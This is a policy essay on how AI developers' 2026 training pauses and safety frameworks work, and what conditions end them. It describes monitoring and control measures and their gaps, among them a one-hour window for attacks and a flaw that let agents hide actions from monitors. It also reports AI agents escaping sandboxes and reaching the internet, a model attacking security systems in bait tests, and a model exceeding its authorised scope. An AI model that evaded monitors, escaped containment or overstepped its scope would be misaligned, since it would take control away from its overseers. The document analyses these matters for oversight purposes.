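Anthropic repeatedly changed the terms of its safety policy, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop.

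Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For instance, it argued that the few employees who would be able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. These reasons may be good, but a company is under less pressure to meet conditions that it can change as it approaches them.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

With Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company gave up its general pledge to pause. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) claimed some successes for the old policy. It had pushed staff to build better filters against help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then gave three reasons why the policy could not continue as it was:

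- Tests often gave no clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
- Governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to regulate, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
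- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND calls its strictest standard for protecting weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

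Anthropic's experience counts against part of the case made in 2023. Supporters expected that evidence of danger would become clearer as models improved, and that willingness to stop would grow with it. Anthropic found that the evidence stayed unclear and that policymakers in Washington lost interest. The pledge was also easy to adopt because most of the burden would come later, at levels where the safeguards were hardest to build and stopping would help rivals most.

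Alaga and Schuett anticipated the problem with competitors, so their scheme has other developers pause too. Anthropic's former pledge applied regardless of what other developers did.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for announcing the change openly and in advance. But he says people had relied on the promises, and breaking them makes it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic or coordinate with it. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the promises and now considers such specific commitments a mistake.

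In the earlier *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) takes a looser view of if-then commitments, comparing them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. He argues that mature risk management could take decades, so the choice is between rough commitments now and rigorous ones that arrive too late. He suggests that critics should focus less on a framework's lack of rigour than on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions.

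That advice is sensible for a test or a filter, but less suitable for a promise to stop, which is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so is expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him up because he knew he would later beg them to let him go.

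Still, a pause by Anthropic alone would have gained little time, so the greater loss may be to coordination. A rival willing to stop if Anthropic did can no longer count on Anthropic to do so.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

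| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
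| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make such an argument or Anthropic cannot tell | No commitment to delay |

A careful company with careless rivals is in the third situation, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. This may also be the usual situation, given Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that does not commit it to pausing. Even in the first situation, a delay can end because a competitor catches up, without the model becoming any safer.

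Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers already impose. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a model.

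The threshold for automated research soon tested the new rules. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of AI's own contribution, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed brings two years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

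Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and says that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, the company addressed a case that people had raised by specifying that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

The nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 5 November 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

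Five days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this claim on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

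Under the old design, crossing the threshold would have immediately raised the question of whether the required safeguards were ready and, if not, whether the company would stop. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review if its public risk report leaves out important information, but it has to delay only if one of the two situations in the table applies. A company that can't say exactly when it crossed a threshold would also struggle to prove that no competitor is about to cross it.

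ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that when Anthropic delayed training at the end of November, Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it, whereas a conditional pause is supposed to begin in response to a specific risk.

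### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to a partial pause in August 2026 that was closer to the original design. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level, and that the company was pausing some of the work.

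OpenAI stopped work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level. Anthropic had complained that tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and one solution is to stop work when a model may have crossed one. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. If the company had waited for that conclusion, the work would have continued for another 25 days under weaker controls.

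OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face as the two reasons for the new controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the requirements.

On the computers where OpenAI trains and tests its models, code that a model writes has to run in stronger isolation, with tighter limits on network access. OpenAI continuously tests the security of these environments.

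Other rules concern monitoring. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. A real attack could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

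OpenAI let each workload resume once it met the new standard, and gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into secure environments. It set no date for resuming the rest. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The standard is a usable exit condition because an engineer can check whether a training environment is isolated and monitored.

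OpenAI set an additional condition for its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Before starting, it would use smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It did not say what kind of evidence, or how much, would be enough. In both cases OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met the condition.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI says the new safeguards will be tougher, whereas Anthropic loosened its promise to stop. Both companies revised their rules just as the rules began to matter, so outsiders can't safely rely on terms a company wrote years earlier.

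Google DeepMind launched its Frontier Safety Framework in early 2024. According to Karnofsky, the company listed capabilities it intended to test for and stronger protections the results might require. It called the framework exploratory and expected it to change considerably. The framework's basic structure resembles OpenAI's, in that a test result prompts the company to add protections matched to the capability, and the company runs the process itself. OpenAI's handling of Astra went further by showing how a stop works in practice, including which workloads could restart and how quickly staff have to answer an alarm.

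### Safeguards and alignment

Most of these conditions concern safeguards around a model, and a company can meet them without making the model any better aligned. For example, strong isolation can stop a model that would attack other companies' computers from doing so, without changing its tendency to attack. This difference is easy to miss because OpenAI counts alignment as one of its three kinds of safeguard, alongside monitoring and security.

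Companies understandably concentrate on safeguards because they can test them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those of outsiders from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. No similar comparison would show whether a model will behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

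Alaga and Schuett also focused on dangerous capabilities. They said a failed alignment test could in principle trigger a pause too, but left this for later work.

Anthropic asks for evidence about alignment at two points in its recommendations for the whole industry. One concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies, where they could influence how developers train and test later systems. Anthropic says the developer of such a system should make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument might combine monitoring, restrictions on access, tests showing that the system is incapable of sabotage, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Only the last is evidence about alignment, and a developer could rely mainly on the others.

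The standard is higher for systems that automate AI research. A developer should show either that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are "otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". The second option still lets a developer rely on strong enough safeguards. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then have done much of the research behind the risk assessment, so developers have to consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence.

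Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally, but it does promise to assess its models' alignment systematically (partly by examining what happens inside them), test its own auditing methods, and publish the results. It must reach a particular standard only when one of its two commitments to delay applies.

Relying on safeguards becomes a problem when models grow capable enough to defeat them, as a rough calculation shows. The risk of catastrophe is the chance that a model is misaligned enough to attempt something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, the risk is 1%. If the next model is no better aligned but can defeat the same safeguards half the time, the risk rises to 10%. To bring it back to 1% without better safeguards, researchers would have to reduce the chance of misalignment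 from 20% to 2%.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a reason to change the condition for ending a pause as models improve. If a model can't defeat its safeguards, a company can reasonably resume once they are in place, but if the model might defeat them, the company also needs evidence about what the model would do if it succeeded. Anthropic's "strong argument" and OpenAI's "more evidence" both suggest this requirement, but neither company has published a result that would oblige it to stay paused.

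## What the company pauses of 2026 waited for

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. What they waited for before restarting is the best evidence so far of how exit conditions work in practice. The pauses came amid a run of incidents in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported such incidents since July, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

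The table covers four stops that the companies have described in some detail. "RL" is reinforcement learning.

| What stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Work done meanwhile | Length | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | The July attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Stronger isolation, simulated attacks, more monitoring | Two weeks | OpenAI |
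| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | Working safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Smaller training runs and tests, stricter rules for training environments | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | AI agents tried to break out, and staff repaired the flaws they found | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |
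| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security | Protected computing clusters, review of training data, staff transfers | November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic |

As the last column shows, each company decided for itself when it could restart. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks in the summer, as it wrote on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

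### The summer pause at OpenAI

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause in training covered only RL on models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day.

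Two weeks could be enough because much of what OpenAI needed already existed. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its riskiest training runs, and it extended the monitoring to all RL training and tests that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, after a retrospective test, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Those safeguards were stronger than the ones on its own research. Closing that gap takes a lot of engineering, but engineers know how to do it and can tell when they have finished.

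Alignment had a smaller and vaguer part in the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two weeks as time to secure its research environments and widen its monitoring. On 1 September, it added that it had strengthened "alignment training and thresholds", but it did not say what the thresholds were.

The hold on the largest run is more revealing because OpenAI had named evidence of alignment as part of the condition for restarting. It restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold. In *Path to Astra*, it said that the new safety and security requirements were in place and that it had held back the larger runs while it set higher standards for their training environments. It did not say which evidence of alignment had satisfied it.

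The closest thing to an answer is a set of test results for Astra in the same post. OpenAI added bait to the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Another test examined what a model did after an automatic reviewer refused its command. The model could stop, find a safer alternative, or try to get round the refusal, and Astra never tried to get round it.

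These are good results on the kind of behaviour that caused the pause, but they concern the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release, and the restarted run was for future versions. More RL gives a model more chances to learn to exploit loopholes, so good behaviour before the run is weak evidence about behaviour after it. A model may also leave bait alone because it recognises a test. OpenAI designed and ran the tests and reported the results itself.

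On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A reader in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* noticed that the company seemed to be pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks. But the pause had already ended when OpenAI described it.

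### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's stated condition for ending the September pause was much looser. The company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, and it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Nobody outside the company could have shown that this condition was unmet, because almost any new safeguard would count as additional and only OpenAI could report on its own confidence.

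OpenAI's work during the pause was more rigorous than it had promised. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart. Staff fixed the weaknesses, tightened limits on network access, and improved the systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

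OpenAI could fail this test, and at first it did, which makes the test a better exit condition than most of those proposed for longer pauses. But the company's summary of the outcome, which The Tribune also quotes, is carefully worded. It rules out only a way online that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from the monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, or that the monitors would notice in time. A second round of attacks on the repaired systems, with no escapes, would be much better evidence than a list of repairs.

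The repairs addressed why the model was able to reach the internet in the incident, but not why it tried to. Nothing in the reported work would make a model less inclined to look for a way out, so the next model may well test the new barriers too. At the start of September, OpenAI had acknowledged that safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and said it wanted future models that never trigger those safeguards.

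News of OpenAI's pause spread at once. The company announced the end of the pause only on 23 October, 22 days after it had resumed training, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those 22 days, a rival that wanted to match the pause, or a regulator trying to follow it, would have had good reason to think that OpenAI was still waiting. For several companies to pause together, each will need to know the same day if another restarts.

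### Anthropic's wait until January

Anthropic's delay, which the company may extend in January, is unusual because no incident caused it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has meanwhile begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Small-scale research continues, and the company is reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that work on RL, pretraining and running models, have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

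The delay therefore does part of what Shavit wanted at OpenAI, which was to move people as well as gain time. If 150 people moved from capabilities to safety for the six weeks, they would add about 17 person-years of safety work, and they would not have to return to capabilities work in January.

A company that pauses before pretraining can only wait for preparations, such as better data, repaired environments and safer storage for the weights. It can't wait for evidence that the new model is aligned, because the model doesn't exist yet. Anthropic could complete all the preparations and still produce a badly aligned model, which it would discover only later in training. A condition based on the model's behaviour therefore has to come at that stage or before release.

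Anthropic has not published a measure of the progress it needs by January. According to Exame (2026), its safety roadmap gives two dates around then, 15 December for a proposal on outside evaluators and 15 January for a policy framework on the pace of development. The company can finish both documents on time whatever the state of its alignment research.

It is also unclear how much alignment had to do with the decision. The prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the reason given in the prospectus was better protection against theft of the weights. Amodei's essay five weeks later gave alignment as a second reason. Perhaps the prospectus left it out because investors care more about theft, or perhaps Anthropic widened the purpose of the delay once it had begun. Preventing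 theft is worthwhile, since a stolen model would run without its maker's monitoring, but it doesn't change how the model behaves.

### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI made the year's clearest decision on alignment grounds when it dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised.

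Here the problem was the model's own behavior. Stronger isolation would not have solved it, because customers want a model that can act in their systems. OpenAI had no list of repairs to work through, and because it had shelved the model, it had no date to meet.

The failure also casts doubt on the evidence that OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier. The company had called Astra its most aligned model so far, largely because Astra respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope, but the next version had trouble with this. If GPT-6.1 came out of the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, whatever evidence of alignment the company collected beforehand did not predict the result. If it came from other training, the case still shows that good behaviour in one version may not survive into the next, as Thomas Kwa predicts in his argument about untested generations. However, the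 tests did find the problem, and OpenAI acted on the results when a release was weeks away.

In an earlier case, OpenAI paused access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed during limited trials among staff. The company wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened both the model and its safeguards, then restored access under monitoring. This comes close to a proper exit condition for alignment, since the model had to change and new tests had to cover the change. But the tests were based on faults that had already appeared, so a model that misbehaves in some new way could pass them all.

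When OpenAI paused because it needed better security or monitoring, it resumed training within weeks. If the problem was a model's behaviour, the company either dealt with the particular faults it had seen or set the model aside. Neither company has yet announced that it restarted a large training run because research had shown the resulting model would be aligned.

### What outsiders could check

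Outsiders examined parts of OpenAI's defences but did not decide whether any pause could end. METR and a similar group, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs. This gap is serious because better monitoring was one of OpenAI's reasons for restarting.

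Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that its delay happened. No outsider saw the original date in November, and none will see when pretraining begins. The author still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic is less closed than that suggests. Exame reports that in October the company took in six people from METR, who have desks, equipment and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They do not see customers' data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. With this access, they could probably find out whether a large training run had started. They could also say publicly whether they thought the preparations were adequate, but Anthropic could start the run even if they said the preparations were inadequate.

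Companies know little about one another either. OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Business Standard points out that there is also no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Even an auditor with full access would therefore have to choose which standard to apply.

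### The price of pausing

OpenAI said in August that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and later that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure for either. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack on Hugging Face had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the work that researchers could not do in the meantime.

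Google did not wait. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to the calls for regulation. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. All four came out after OpenAI's September pause had ended, and the last came out in the month when Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. The releases are a poor measure of what the other companies lost by pausing, since Google had probably trained most of these models before its rivals' delays could make any difference. Anthropic will feel the effect of its delay in 2027, when its next model is ready at least six weeks later than planned.

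Anthropic's customers noticed little in the meantime, because the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. It has put the general release of further frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June may have set it back more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

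By Carlsmith's reckoning, pauses this short need to reduce risk only slightly to be justified. At his figure of 0.75% a year for an average individual, a six-week pause is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points, and an 11-day pause if it lowers it by about 0.02. This assumes that the pause delays everyone. If rivals carry on, the overall delay is shorter, but the pause also reduces only the risk from one company's models.

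Altman had accepted the principle a week before the September pause. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, but that its drawbacks are well worth accepting and that no competitive pressure from other American companies could justify recklessness.

### Whether the pauses serve the companies

In the pauses of 2026, the company that stopped gave its rivals time to catch up, so sceptics' suspicion that the companies have something to gain doesn't explain them. The suspicion is reasonable about a pause that binds the whole industry. In June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Its revenue would continue during a pause while its competitors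 stood still.

Tech Trenches suspects instead that the delay works as advertising. Before the share sale, Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Anthropic released its paid products on schedule and delayed a training run that outsiders cannot see.

The share price supports this only weakly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, so investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a disaster. But a major index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares regardless of the news. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier.

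Amodei has answered the general charge by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, including the delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial and does not think any of the decisions was a scheme. But he believes other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, including some the public could not see.

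A pause can serve a company's interests and still make people safer. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its weights or its agents attack another firm, so it has commercial reasons to stop and repair its security. It has much weaker commercial reasons to wait for alignment research, which may take years and might never produce a clear answer. Self-interest would therefore produce roughly what happened in 2026, when companies paused briefly for security work and set few conditions that depended on alignment. Commercial motives will be a much less convincing explanation if Anthropic extends its delay in January because its alignment work has fallen short, with no incident forcing the decision and shareholders waiting for the next model.

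## Which research may continue during a pause

Most research continued during the company pauses of 2026. OpenAI stopped some training runs while other work went on, and Anthropic exempts safety research from its self-imposed waiting period. Continuing research does little harm in a pause of a few weeks, but in a halt lasting years, researchers who kept finding better training methods would steadily cancel out the limits on computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

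Restrictions on AI research that are too broad could stop the alignment research needed to end the pause. But if they cover too little, AI will keep getting more capable during the pause.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, a halving every eight months. At the threefold rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A training run at the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations would then match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

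Regulators could respond by cutting the limits to a third each year. The table shows where that leads.

| Years into the halt | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth in today's terms | Limit that would hold capability constant | Cluster as useful as 16 H100 chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 chips |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 of a chip |
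| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 of a chip |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 of a chip |

At this rate, a home computer would do the work of today's 16-chip cluster after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, given that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

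Steady progress gives regulators some warning, but sudden jumps would not. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power than present methods. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has also suggested that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress means reproducing abilities that somebody has already achieved, so the figure matters more for cheap copies of today's best models than for superintelligence.

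Limits on chips would slow this research but not stop it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s is half the hardware anyone could keep undeclared under MIRI's agreement, and 10²¹ operations is a tenth of the computation that needs permission. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale. If large training runs were halted, researchers would still have plenty of ideas but could not reliably find out which ones matter. Nobody knows how much this alone would slow them down.

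Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become a gain of 1–12%. After thirty years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, an improvement that would take about three years at the unrestricted rate. This assumes that progress falls in proportion to effort, but it might fall less if the few people who carried on were unusually good. Still, even a ban that some people broke could keep the limits on computing power useful for decades.

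### What Article VIII restricts

MIRI's agreement puts its research rules in Article VIII. It restricts only research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed
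- methods for training AI across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training runs
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The rules cover other approaches to AI as well as machine learning, so that researchers can't avoid them by switching techniques. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

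Restricted research is either "controlled" or "prohibited". Controlled research may continue, but governments monitor it and make it available to the agreement's technical body for review. Member states may not carry out prohibited research, allow it on their territory, or assist it elsewhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

A Research Controls division within the technical body decides which research is controlled and which is prohibited. Every member state sends a representative to the division, which answers researchers' questions and can change both the boundary between the two classes and the definition of restricted research. The director's emergency powers and the American and Chinese vetoes apply to research controls as they do to the training limits.

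Article VIII states a purpose and leaves most of the details to a committee. That is sensible because the field changes every few months, but it makes the halt's effect on alignment research very hard to predict. When a reader asked online how the category would work, a member of MIRI's team said they didn't yet have good answers about the details. Scher's 2026 paper is about how to enforce a research ban and explicitly leaves open which research to ban.

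For mid-sized training runs, inspectors also check the code against the technical body's list of approved techniques for designing a model, selecting its data and adjusting its weights. An unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has done banned research, so the check also catches people who invent a method on a small hidden cluster and then try to use it on a large monitored one.

### Where alignment research stands

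Article VIII does not mention alignment or interpretability. The closest thing to a safety exemption is the technical body's power to allow larger training runs for "safety evaluations", but this power does not clearly extend to research that Article VIII prohibits.

An alignment research project is legal unless the committee decides that it would advance AI toward superintelligence. The agreement expressly protects applications such as medical diagnosis, but not alignment research, because most alignment researchers work on general-purpose systems.

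The limits on training runs would allow many experiments. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, by the usual rule of thumb. Training an existing model with 70 billion weights on a billion more tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, a twenty-fourth of the amount that requires permission. But Article VIII applies to experiments of any size, so an alignment researcher could be free to run a small experiment under the training rules and still break the law by trying a new method in it.

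A method that worked would have to go on the approved list before anyone could try it in a mid-sized run. The articles on training and research set no deadline for that decision. If each approval took a year, a programme that needed five rounds of improvement at that scale would spend five years waiting. A fast track for alignment methods would remove much of this delay, and MIRI could add one without weakening the ban.

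### Checking what researchers do

Under Article IX, each country assigns an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary of restricted research, tell them the rules, and punish violations. The agency also needs a secure way for people to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors inside organisations that might resume restricted research.

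Monitoring researchers is feasible only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 people credited on six leading models, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. Scher had put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The people critical to frontier development may number only in the hundreds.

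The number of interviewers needed grows quickly if the restrictions widen. If an interviewer can hold 200 interviews a year, interviewing 5,000 researchers twice a year would take 50 interviewers. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, and interviewing all of them twice a year would take 10,000 interviewers. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring chip manufacturers as companies, which would be cheaper than monitoring their employees.

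They would also offer researchers incentives. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which is a lot for a research programme but little for a treaty meant to prevent human extinction.

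Scher's later paper describes 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban. For secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks, such as having an AI read all the code and alert inspectors only when it finds something suspicious. His example of an alert is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". Many alignment researchers write novel training algorithms, so this system would often flag their work. They would need to register their plans in advance, as he also proposes, and reviewers would need to know enough about alignment to judge those plans.

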